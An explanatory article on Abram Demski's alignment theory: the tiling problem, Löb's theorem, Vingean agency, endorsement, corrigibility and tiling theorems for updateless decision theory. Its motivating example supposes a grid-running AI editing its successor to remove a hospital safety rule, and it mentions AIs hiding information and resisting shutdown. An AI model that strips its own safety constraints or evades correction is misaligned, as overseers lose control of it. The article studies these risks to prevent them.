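# Abram Demski on trust between agents: Vingean agency and the tiling problem

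## The problem of trusting a successor, and how Demski restated it

In AI safety theory, the tiling problem is the question of when an agent that can change itself, or build a successor, would choose to keep the properties it has. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, posed it in 2013 for agents that act only on mathematical proofs. In 2024 Abram Demski, a researcher best known for *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant, restated it as the question of when one mind can trust another whose actions it cannot predict. His 2026 mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still lists this as his main line of work. He starts with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself, and aims to clarify when humans can justifiably trust AI.

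Suppose an AI runs a city's power grid and can edit the version of itself that will run tomorrow. Its designers built in a rule against cutting power to hospitals. Tomorrow's version will face faults and storms that today's version has never faced, and will decide what to do using calculations that today's version hasn't done. Today's version can leave it free to decide, or it can interfere, for example by fixing some decisions in advance or by removing the hospital rule because it conflicts with another goal. If the AI would prefer to remove the rule, the rule protects hospitals only until the AI is able to edit its own code.

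In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of an agent's properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The word comes from tiling a plane, but here the pattern repeats through time instead of space. They define tiling for a set because a desirable property rarely tiles alone. The hospital rule survives only if the AI also keeps reasoning soundly about what its edits do, so that habit must survive too, along with anything else the argument depends on. A tiling theorem therefore usually describes the outline of a whole design.

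There is a cheap way to get trust, which is to work out in advance everything the successor will do and check it. But an agent that had already computed all of tomorrow's decisions would have no need of a successor to make them. So Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who wrote the 2013 paper, laid down the Vingean principle: a tiling result must not assume that the trusting agent can predict exactly what the trusted one will do. Trust has to come from more abstract knowledge, such as knowing by what rule the successor decides. (The name is a nod to the novelist Vernor Vinge, and Demski later built an account of agency itself on the same idea.)

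### Agents that act only on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is an early draft that MIRI released in June 2013 after two workshops. Its agent reasons in a formal theory T, which one can picture as the usual axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent's actions have to meet a criterion G, for example "the hospitals keep their power". The agent takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G".

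Now let the action be switching on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The parent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will lead to G. It does not know which action the successor will take. It does know that the successor will take no action b without first finding a proof in T that b leads to G. So the parent can get as far as "T proves that b leads to G". It needs "b leads to G". To cross from the one to the other, for an action it cannot name in advance, it needs T to prove statements of the form

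□φ → φ

where □φ abbreviates "T proves φ". In words: if T proves something, that thing is so.

The Vingean principle makes this step unavoidable. If the parent could list the successor's actions, it could prove each one harmless directly and would not have to ask whether proofs in T are reliable in general.

A human mathematician who believes T's axioms takes the step without noticing it. T cannot. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, holds for any theory with enough arithmetic to talk about its own proofs:

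If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can vouch for its own proofs of φ, in other words, only where it can prove φ anyway. Let φ be the falsehood 0 = 1. If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would yield a proof in T of 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent. So no consistent T proves □φ → φ for every φ. That is the Löbian obstacle. (Readers who know Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, will recognise it here.)

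The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". It also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical and T can reproduce the check. So it proves φ. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □L → □φ. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, hence □L, and hence φ.

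The obvious repair is to give the parent a stronger theory than its child, but this works for only a limited number of generations. Start with a theory T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because neither theory asserts its own soundness. T₂, T₃ and so on can be built the same way. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a child with T₉, which can approve a grandchild with T₈, but after ten generations the line reaches T₀, and an agent with T₀ has no weaker theory in the sequence to approve. Starting with a higher theory only postpones this. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, which is an odd result for a process meant to be self-improvement.

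Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but said in their abstract that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

Yudkowsky insisted on proof, even though no real AI would work like this, because of how risk adds up. If each rewrite carries even a one-in-a-thousand independent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a thousand rewrites safely is about 37 percent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a small, independent risk each time. A proof is as good as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, the thousandth rewrite adds no new risk.

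A commenter on the announcement doubted that this work would prove relevant. The commenter wrote that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own weights, and that with so many candidate models, there was only a tiny chance that work on one of them would prove useful. Yudkowsky answered that the point was to have some formal starting place, because then one can state exactly what the formalism fails to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed two such failures. First, their method relied on the fact that a proof stays valid when premises are added. New evidence can turn a good bet into a bad one, so the method did not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Second, they had no acceptable decision rule for agents with limited computing power. Demski's later work is about these two gaps.

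### What changes with probabilities

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford, had already offered a way to approach the probabilistic case by observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If we replace "T proves φ" with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a", for some small a, Löb's proof fails at the step where T proves that it proves L. A system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can determine them only to within some margin, which can be arbitrarily small but never zero. Because of this margin, the argument ends with a claim about a slightly higher probability for L than the one in L itself, so the proof cannot be completed.

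Armstrong also had a direct counterexample. Let F be a contradiction. The system can prove not-F, so it can prove that it gives not-F a probability of at least 0.99. If it also knows that the probabilities of F and not-F add up to one, it can prove that it gives F at most 0.01. It can then prove "if I give F a probability of at least one half, F is true", because the "if" part is false. By Löb's pattern it would then have to prove F, but it does not. The same argument fails for a proof-based theory, because such a theory cannot prove that it has no proof of F.

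This removes an obstacle but does not show that any agent does trust its successor. Armstrong thought that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, but, as Demski and colleagues note, he gave no positive tiling result based on this. One difficulty was that probability theory, unlike logic, lacked well-tested tools for self-reference. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein at MIRI supplied such tools in reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. Demski objects that this amounts to prophecy, because it lets the trusting agent foresee the trusted one's choices in detail and so gives up the Vingean principle.

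### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski set out his version of the problem in November 2024, while advertising for collaborators, and more formally in *Understanding Trust*, dated March 2025. The agent now maximises expected utility instead of looking for proofs that its actions meet a criterion. It weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. Demski calls an agent at the instant of one decision an "agent-moment". One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance to make any of a specified range of modifications. A design tiles if its earlier agent-moments trust its later ones, where the range includes modifications that would destroy the properties in question.

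This condition is much weaker than the 2013 rule, under which a proof-based parent needed a guarantee covering everything its successor might do. An expected-utility trustor only needs to expect no improvement from any available change, so it can trust a successor that it expects to make occasional mistakes. The definition also counts a trustor as trusting a trustee when it doesn't care what the trustee does. Tiling preserves an AI's goals whether they are good or bad, so if tiling succeeds, an AI with terrible goals will trust a successor that shares them.

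| | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | Demski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts when | it has a proof that the action meets a criterion | the action has the highest expected utility |
| It leaves a successor alone when | it can prove that the successor's proofs are reliable | no available change to the successor has higher expected utility |
| Main difficulty | Löb's theorem | judging how good the successor's choices will be without knowing what they are |

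The definition allows the trustor and trustee to be different agents, which lets Demski and colleagues name four uses for tiling theorems. The power grid illustrates the AI-to-AI use, determining whether a safety property will last in a system that could remove it. As a precaution, they want an answer even for systems whose builders think they have ruled out self-modification. In 2024, Demski said that if an AI would drop its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it.

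When the trustor is a human and the trustee is an AI, the question becomes a version of the alignment problem. If people built AIs according to a certain proposal, would they have reason to regret it? The authors think this case may matter even more than the AI-to-AI case, because it bears on which safety properties are worth preserving.

Demski's definition of trust also gives a model of corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it, if the AI is the one trusting a human. The AI could interfere with a person's decision to modify it or shut it down, but does not prefer to. It should also have no wish to bring about the modification or shutdown.

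The remaining use is as a test of decision theories, and it involves no particular AI. If a decision theory recommends replacing itself with another, it is flawed by its own standards. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to weigh only what its act will cause, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller sum alone. An agent following causal decision theory takes both the box and the smaller sum, because its choice can't change what is already in the box. But if asked before the prediction, it would rather become an agent that takes only the box. Demski favours updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting, and most of his theorems are about this theory.

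### Does anyone need to study full self-modification?

In the 2024 call, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and still did. He blamed this partly on timelines, since tiling results were very theoretical and far from giving concrete advice. Others have worked on tiling since. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, reports working with four mentees in spring 2025, two of whom, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors. James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to the proof-based problem. He suggests that a program should prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. He expects this approach to be brittle and says the idea is not new.

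A commenter on the 2024 call was sceptical. The Löbian obstacle seemed important to them for an AI that improves itself without limit to superintelligence, but it made everything harder. They asked Demski why he didn't assume a "fixed meta level", a learning algorithm that never changes but is general enough for the AI it produces to become very powerful. They suggested that it might be easier to prove useful things about such a system.

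Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach himself. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him, and he found their solutions "much less suspicious-looking". He also thought the proof-based approach had the wrong goal, which was to prove a safety condition for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of the system as a whole, prove that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly off.

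That answers the complaint about Löb, but not the one about the fixed meta-level. The exchange then turned to how anyone would know that the level stays fixed. The commenter hoped for heuristic arguments about what the learning algorithm converges to. The objection was that people who do not understand the algorithm cannot rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement, and that interesting learning systems take too long to converge for their limiting behavior to be very informative. The commenter thought that good enough guarantees would cover the inner agents too, and the exchange ended there. The commenter is probably right that a fixed level would make the proofs easier, but whether it stays fixed is then a safety question like any other, and somebody has to give a reason to expect that it will.

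Demski kept one place for reasoning in Löb's style, which is cooperation. Consider two programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that both will. Let x be "both cooperate". Then □x → x holds by construction, and Löb's theorem delivers x: they cooperate. The theorem that blocks self-trust here produces an agreement. Demski hoped to get the same effect from a different result, Payor's lemma, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains for a group deciding whether to cooperate:

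If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

The proof needs no self-referential sentence. Trivially, x implies □x → x, so T can show that □x implies □(□x → x), which implies x by the assumption. T has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x), and applying the assumption again gives x. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch used the lemma to prove cooperation in a group. He estimates that his proofs are about a third as long and complex as those that use Löb's theorem.

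Payor's lemma appeals to someone with Demski's programme mainly because it looks much easier than Löb's theorem to carry over to probabilities, and less because it shortens proofs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Löb-based cooperation can fail merely because the parties reason in theories of different strength, even when each has high confidence that both theories are sound. The essay does not work out the decision procedure that would go with a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma.

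## Vingean agency and endorsement: recognising a mind one cannot predict

Under the Vingean principle, trust must not rest on predicting the trusted agent move by move. This leaves open what an observer knows about a mind whose moves it can't foresee. Demski first worked on this question in August 2022, before he restated the tiling problem. He described a kind of agency that disappears if one looks at it too closely.

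### Knowing the goal but not the moves

Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. Because she may know things he doesn't, he can't work out what she will do, but he can work out which results would serve her goals and expect those. Demski calls this Vingean agency. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can expect the grandmaster to win.

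Treating something as an agent usually means crediting it with beliefs as well as goals. Bob gains little by tracking Alice's beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. Suppose Alice wants cheese, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to be on the left or the right. He thinks she has smelled it and is now 90 percent sure of one side, but he can't tell which. On average, then, he estimates her confidence in "left" at 50 percent, the same as his own. If she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left without keeping a separate record of what she believes.

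A commenter pointed out that Alice can be much cleverer than Bob and still lack some of his evidence. Even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would struggle to infer some facts about the world without any outside information. Demski's extreme case excludes this possibility by definition, but real cases often don't. A grid operator who has just taken a phone call about a failed hospital generator knows something that the grid's AI doesn't, however well it plans, and should keep track of that difference in information.

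If Bob comes to know more than Alice, or gets better at calculating what follows from what he knows, her Vingean agency fades. At the far end of this spectrum her behaviour is so simple that he can predict all of it. Demski understands how ants find the food in his house, so from where he stands they have very little Vingean agency. Most of the time, though, he finds it cheaper to forget the mechanism and think that ants simply find the food. He suggests that agency in general may just be Vingean agency from some perspective or other. (Possessing Alice's source code would not by itself take Bob to the far end. As another commenter noted, running a large program may be the only way to see what it will do.)

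Two existing notions of optimization sit near opposite ends of the spectrum. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, calculates the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimizer's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the optimizer has exerted 10 bits of power, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An observer can calculate this without knowing how the optimizer works, and Demski thinks it is arguably a formal version of Vingean agency.

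Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad "basin", even if disturbed on the way. A marble in a bowl fits the definition. Flint treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system. Demski puts this definition at the opposite end from Vingean agency, with an observer who knows the whole system and can trace its path through time.

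Demski objects that the standard theory of agents also starts from predictable behaviour. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one such theorem, and Leonard Savage another. To apply such a theorem, an observer needs a complete list of what the agent would choose, including in situations it will never face. An observer with that list can already predict every choice, so the theory excludes Vingean agency, in which the observer recognises an agent without being able to predict what it will do.

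One commenter saw no problem, because agency is an abstraction and every abstraction becomes useless once the level below it is easy to compute. Someone who could track every molecule could predict the rise of a helium balloon without mentioning density, and nobody thinks this counts against density. Demski replied that the main trouble lies in expected utility theory. It is in many ways the best-developed account of agency, but it makes no empirical predictions and does not connect agency to notions of optimization that ought to be closely related. He compared this to studying balloons atom by atom with no concept of uncertainty. One would notice that a balloon's size depends on the temperature of the air, but could not relate temperature to the atoms. Demski more or less grants that it is harmless if agency stops being a useful concept for an observer who can compute the lower level. He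 is betting that a theory of agents will work better if it includes the observer's ignorance from the start.

Another commenter disputed the claim that Bob can do without a model of Alice's beliefs. Suppose Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows she believes that time and space are relative, but has no idea what that means. He should keep predicting physical events with Newtonian physics, even where it conflicts with her theory. Demski answered that Bob then believes the sentence "time and space are relative" himself, without understanding it, and needs no special rule for Alice. Similarly, a car owner shares a mechanic's belief that wrenches are often useful, but doesn't know when.

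Demski himself then found a harder case. Suppose Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't divide into equations. Bob can learn that she tends to do this and that she often uses the letter beta, but these facts about her behaviour don't follow from his own best view of what to do. Demski was unsure about this case and left it unresolved. Bob can still expect good results from Alice, but his own beliefs no longer give him his best prediction of her actions.

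### Taking another's conclusion as one's own

One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows a difficulty with his measure. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. His measure of the friend's power compares the arrival with a baseline in which the friend turns at random. But Yudkowsky already believes that the friend knows the way, so he expects the car to arrive on time even though the turns look random to him. To get the baseline, he has to remove the friend's competence from his beliefs and keep everything else, which he can do only if he has already identified the friend as an agent. A commenter thought this was natural, since people judge a friend's skill by imagining what a typical person would have done. Demski agreed that it is often clear in practice, but doubted that anyone could write it down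 mathematically without a separate agent-detector.

Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, which appeared on the Alignment Forum on 19 December, therefore builds on a relation that needs only the observer's honest beliefs. Bob *endorses* a process if he would take its conclusions for his own, supposing he knew them. For beliefs, the formula is

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

where P₁ is Bob's probability, P₂ is Alice's, and the bar means "given that". Suppose both think a tossed coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and then Alice gets a look at it. Bob doesn't know what she saw. But his probability for heads, given that she is now 99 percent sure of heads, is 99 percent, and given that she is 1 percent sure, it is 1 percent. So he endorses her belief. She doesn't endorse his. If she saw heads, learning that Bob is still at 50 percent leaves her at 99.

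A commenter asked whether it would be simpler to require P₁(X) = P₂(X), which is symmetrical. Bob could then endorse Alice only where they already agreed, and Demski replied that people who could endorse only their own opinions could never improve. Better information isn't quite enough, however. If Bob thinks that Alice is right only 80 percent of the time when she claims to be 99 percent sure, he would learn a lot from her and still not endorse her, because on hearing "99" he would settle on 80. (Another commenter thought that a related condition, total trust, would suit Demski's purpose better.)

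The quotation marks in the formula stand for a translation. To Bob, Alice's state of mind is a fact about the world, like a thermometer reading, and he has to interpret it as a belief about the coin. Demski admitted that he wasn't very clear about why he needed the quotation marks. He was clearer about why he used Bob's present conditional probability rather than the belief Bob would actually form on hearing Alice's answer. Bob can know the conditional probability now, and he may never hear the answer.

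The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle, a rule of rationality that requires one's present beliefs to endorse one's future beliefs in this way. This is close to tiling because it concerns an agent's attitude to its later self. Demski doesn't accept it as a rule. Someone who plans to be drunk at midnight shouldn't endorse whatever they will believe then.

For decisions he changes the formula. If Alice must choose among three doors, an average of 2 could mean that she prefers door 2 or that she has no idea. So he replaces the probabilities with a choice function C, the procedure by which an agent with given beliefs and a given goal picks from a set of actions A:

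C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a

Both procedures aim at Alice's goal. Bob endorses her choice of *a* if he would also pick *a* were he pursuing her goal and told that she had picked it. He can do this without wanting her to succeed, just as a chess player can endorse the moves that are beating him.

In an earlier version of the essay, Bob always picked the action with the highest expected utility, which implicitly gave him unlimited computing power. Chess has no hidden information, so this Bob would already know the best move and would see no agency in a grandmaster who sometimes missed it. A Bob with a more modest decision procedure would copy the grandmaster.

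Demski distinguishes selection from control by what the goal depends on. A program that finds short routes on a fixed map is selecting, because a route can be scored by its length alone. A driver who wants to arrive early is controlling, because he must form beliefs about traffic he cannot see. Control endorsement is Demski's formal version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent. Optimization thus becomes a type of Vingean agency, in which Bob sees Alice as optimizing for a goal when he would replace his own answer with hers.

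We can often describe the same object as either a controller or a selector. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house, which it has to estimate. We can also describe it as selecting "on" or "off" by a score, but then the score must already contain its estimates. To see Alice as a selector, Bob has to understand how she gets from her information to her choice. Demski therefore wonders whether translating a controller into a selector could expose information that an AI was hiding, but he gives no method for that translation.

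He also uses endorsement to explain how words get their meaning. On his account, a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to correspond to, so the goal in the formula is accuracy. A liar who says "I am very wealthy" is optimizing for an effect on the listener, so the liar's optimization doesn't give the words their meaning. They still have their usual meaning because the wider community of speakers corrects mistakes and discourages lies.

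Endorsement is relative to an observer, who may have bad judgment. Demski uses *legitimacy* for what people actually care about here, and says it is to endorsement as goodness is to utility. A way of reasoning is legitimate if it reliably tends towards the truth, as correct proofs and well-run experiments do. Legitimacy and endorsement can differ, as when a child resents the mathematics homework that later leads to a love of mathematics. Demski suspects that we would ideally align an AI to legitimacy, but can only align it to some form of endorsement and hope that this is close enough. He thinks it would be wrong to build a superintelligence that overrides people's endorsement on the basis of its makers' theory of legitimacy, because the makers would be imposing their own guess on everyone else.

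### Ranking one adviser above another

Endorsement is yes-or-no, unlike Yudkowsky's measure, which comes in degrees. Demski defined a conditional version of endorsement to allow for degrees of trust. Suppose Bob endorses two advisers. If he still follows the second after hearing from the first, but doesn't still follow the first after hearing from the second, he trusts the second more. Demski hoped to rank advisers this way and expected the ranking to be transitive, though he said he hadn't checked.

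Endorsement isn't transitive, as a commenter showed with a counterexample. Someone tosses a fair coin out of Bob's sight, and Bob wins if he names the side that came up. Adviser Y peeks and names the right side, but fails one time in four. Adviser Z does the same but fails only one time in a hundred. Adviser X can't help with the coin, but says "1" if Z has failed and "0" otherwise.

Given advice from X and Y, Bob follows Y, because X's message has no bearing on the coin or on Y. So Y ranks above X. Given Y and Z, he follows Z even when they disagree, because the chance that Z is right and Y wrong is 0.99 × 0.25, or about 25 percent, while the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.75, or under 1 percent. So Z ranks above Y, and transitivity would put Z above X. But given X and Z, Bob does the opposite of what Z advises when X says "1", because he then knows that Z is wrong.

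The commenter adapted the example to beliefs. Y and Z now each fail one time in four, independently, and a third expert pools their reports into one probability. The commenter gives this probability as 15/16 when both point to heads, but it should be 9/10, because Y and Z are both right nine times as often as they are both wrong. With that correction, the example works. Bob prefers the pooled report to Y's and Y's to X's, but abandons the pooled report once X tells him whether Z failed.

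Demski wondered whether some other measure would restore transitivity. The commenter was inclined to forbid advisers from carrying information about each other, but this probably meant making them independent, which seemed too strong. The example doesn't show that trust breaks down along a line of successors, each of which trusts the next, because all the judgments in it are Bob's.

### Agents who are worse at everything

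Another commenter objected that children are plainly agents, although adults do everything more competently. Someone else made the same point about chess, where Alice won't endorse the moves of a player she can beat, even if a weaker player would endorse them.

Demski answered that children quite often count as Vingean agents, because they surprise him in pursuit of their own goals. When they don't surprise him, he would judge them from a more limited perspective, using probability distributions formed with less time, memory or data. Even simple actions may be enough, since according to a further comment, a child who struggles to pick up a toy still does it better than an adult would by choosing the angle of each of the child's joints.

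This lets the children count as agents, but it also makes it easy for other things to qualify. One commenter observed that someone who knows nothing about the chemistry of rock can predict that mountains will wear down. That person foresees the result without foreseeing the steps, yet a mountain has no beliefs. Demski needs some limit on which perspectives count, or on which goals an observer may read into a process. He says an interpretation is better when the goal it assigns is simpler, but that doesn't exclude the mountain, because "get flatter" is a very simple goal.

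### From endorsing to leaving alone

Demski expects endorsement to be more useful for alignment than Flint's basins, though he said he had no well-articulated argument for this. Flint's definition requires dynamics that stay the same over time, so it suits the goal of being president better than the goal of becoming president in 2030. Demski also thinks that showing that people should endorse a given AI is more feasible than modelling the world in enough detail to show that building it leads into a good basin.

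He means "absolute" endorsement there, in which the goal in the formula is the observer's own. Demski speculates that if Bob absolutely endorses Alice's actions, he should be fine with her modifying his source code, which would connect the idea to corrigibility.

It also gives Bob a reason not to interfere with her. Suppose he maximises expected utility and must decide, before she acts, whether to leave her free or force some action b. For each action she might pick, he expects that action to do at least as well as b, given that she picked it. Averaging over those cases, he expects to do at least as well by leaving her free, without having to predict her choice. This trust respects the Vingean principle, but it covers only one decision and assumes that forcing an action changes nothing else in the world. Demski proved no theorem about agents that rewrite themselves and didn't explain in the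 essay when an agent would endorse its successor.

Demski concluded that such a successor would be updateless. Bob judges Alice by P₁, his beliefs before he learns what she has learned. If she reconsiders her plan after each observation, she may depart from the plan that looked best under P₁, and then she looks like less of an agent to him. An updateless Alice keeps to that plan. Demski added that Bob should probably be updateless too, and judge her by his prior.

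## Tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Because an updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to doing, it should have little reason to constrain its later self, which will keep the commitment anyway. That makes UDT a natural candidate for tiling, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing that it tiles. *Understanding Trust* presents three such theorems.

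### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem illustrates updatelessness. Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this, and the coin has landed heads.

An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay. So does one that follows evidential decision theory, which means choosing whichever action would be the best news. Either agent knows that the coin landed heads, so it would gain nothing by paying the $10. An updateless agent pays because it judges the choice from before the toss, when paying on heads is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45, and refusing is worth nothing.

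A causal or evidential agent can make this calculation too. Given the chance before the toss, it would rewire itself to pay on heads, so it doesn't tile. Threats raise the same problem. A threat to retaliate may deter an attack, but once the attack has come, retaliating only makes the agent worse off, so an agent following either theory wouldn't do it.

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, picks a response to one observation at a time:

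π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here π\* is the agent's policy, a function from observations to actions, and u is its utility. "Argmax" means the action *a* that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The expectation E uses the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before observing *o*, so the tails world still counts after the coin has landed heads. Inside the expectation, "π\*(o) = a" stands for the agent's thought "I do *a* when I see *o*", which it can consider even for actions it will not take.

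In 2010 Dai noticed that an agent following this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter lets the agent press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and lets it press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these terms throughout. If it thinks its other press will probably be red, it presses red.

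Demski and colleagues say only "probably", but the threshold can be calculated. Let q be the agent's probability that its other press is green, whatever it presses now. Pressing green is then worth 10q dollars in expectation and pressing red 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red whenever q is below 1/3. At q = 0.2, red is worth $4 and green $2. If the agent reasons this way in both rounds, it presses red twice and ends up with $5, so its pessimism about the other press turns out to be correct.

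Now suppose the agent can, in the first round, press green and also rewire itself to press green in the second. That is worth the full $10, so it prefers to modify itself. Even at a more optimistic q = 0.9, where the agent would press green without modifying itself for an expected $9, forcing the second press is worth a dollar more. The preference disappears only when the agent is certain that it will press green in the other round.

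(The trouble depends on telling the agent which round it is in. If both rounds looked the same to it, one choice would settle both presses, and UDT 1.0 would pick green.)

Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax_π E(u | π\* = π)

Green in both rounds is the best policy, so the agent adopts it.

### When one calculation settles everything

To prove anything about self-modification, Demski and colleagues need a way to compare an agent that modifies itself with one that doesn't. In their formalism, a self-modifying action forces the agent's response to certain other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, if the action is a robot resoldering its own circuits, the counterpart is the robot pretending to resolder them.

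A policy that contains self-modifying actions can be converted into an *effective policy*, which has no self-modifications but produces the same outward behaviour. The conversion replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and writes in the responses that the action would have forced, repeating until no self-modification is left. For example, "press green and force green next time" becomes "press green both times". The construction requires every modification to work with certainty, and it excludes endless loops of modifications and cases where the order of modifications would change the result.

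The theorems also need a fairness assumption, since an environment could punish agents for tiling. Punishing an agent for walking east is fair, because it could have walked another way, but punishing it for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. The first version used, Policy Fairness, states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This also excludes an ordinary reason for hard-wiring a decision, which is to save computation. If looking up a stored answer took less computation than calculating one, two agents could behave identically but have different expected utilities.

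Theorem 1: under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The proof is short. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification and has the same effective behaviour. The two are equally good by Policy Fairness, so every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single maximisation picks the response to every possible observation, so one decision-maker never has to trust another. Repeating the calculation at each decision doesn't help, because the agent still isn't reasoning about other versions of itself. Nobody could build a powerful agent this way either, since a real agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. The Vingean principle requires a tiling result to allow for that.

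UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. But the button problem shows that an agent using it sometimes prefers to modify itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming Policy Coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, judged on its own, is at least as good as the one the agent takes in the same situation.

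Theorem 2: if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.

Suppose the agent did strictly prefer a self-modifying action at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is equally good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the action this version takes at the same observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action modifies nothing, which contradicts the supposition.

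The result depends almost entirely on the second step. In the button problem at q = 0.2, "green both times" is as good a policy as "press green and force green", since both earn $10. When the actions are evaluated individually, however, pressing green alone is worth $2, while pressing green and forcing green is worth $10. Policy Coordination simply assumes that this mismatch doesn't occur. Demski and colleagues call it "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. An agent that meets this condition trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it does, and its decision procedure contributes little to that trust.

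### Trust from knowing the rule

In Theorem 3, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Suppose the AI running the power grid could hard-wire tonight how it will respond to tomorrow's storm warning. The formalism has no explicit notion of time, but the example includes one to make the theorem easier to follow. The theorem needs five assumptions.

Under Limited Self-Modification, each self-modifying action changes the AI's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces cannot itself be a self-modification. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, if the AI was already going to give a response, forcing that response is worth exactly as much as taking the otherwise identical action that modifies nothing.

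Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the AI is certain that tomorrow's response will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know which response that is. Under Action Coordination, it is also certain that the response that looks best by itself belongs to the best pair of actions, one for tonight and one for tomorrow. Faith in Joint Argmax applies when the AI knows tomorrow's response only as "the one in the best pair". If it takes the best action it can tonight, it must expect to do at least as well as the best pair would do if both actions were named explicitly.

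Let V(a) be the expected utility of doing *a* tonight, and V(a, b) that of doing *a* tonight and *b* in the storm. Let *m* be the act of hard-wiring response *r*, and m′ its twin. An action is "ordinary" if it modifies nothing.

1. V(m) = V(m′, r), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the largest V(a, r) over all ordinary actions *a*, because m′ is one of them.
3. That is at most the largest V(a, b) over all ordinary *a* and all responses *b*, because *r* is one of the responses.
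4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most the largest V(a, "the response in the best pair").
5. By Action Coordination, this equals the largest V(a, "the response that looks best by itself").
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the AI was already certain that its response would fit this description. Adding it as a condition changes nothing, which leaves the largest V(a).

So hard-wiring the response is no better than the best ordinary action. Since *m* was an arbitrary self-modification, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to self-modify.

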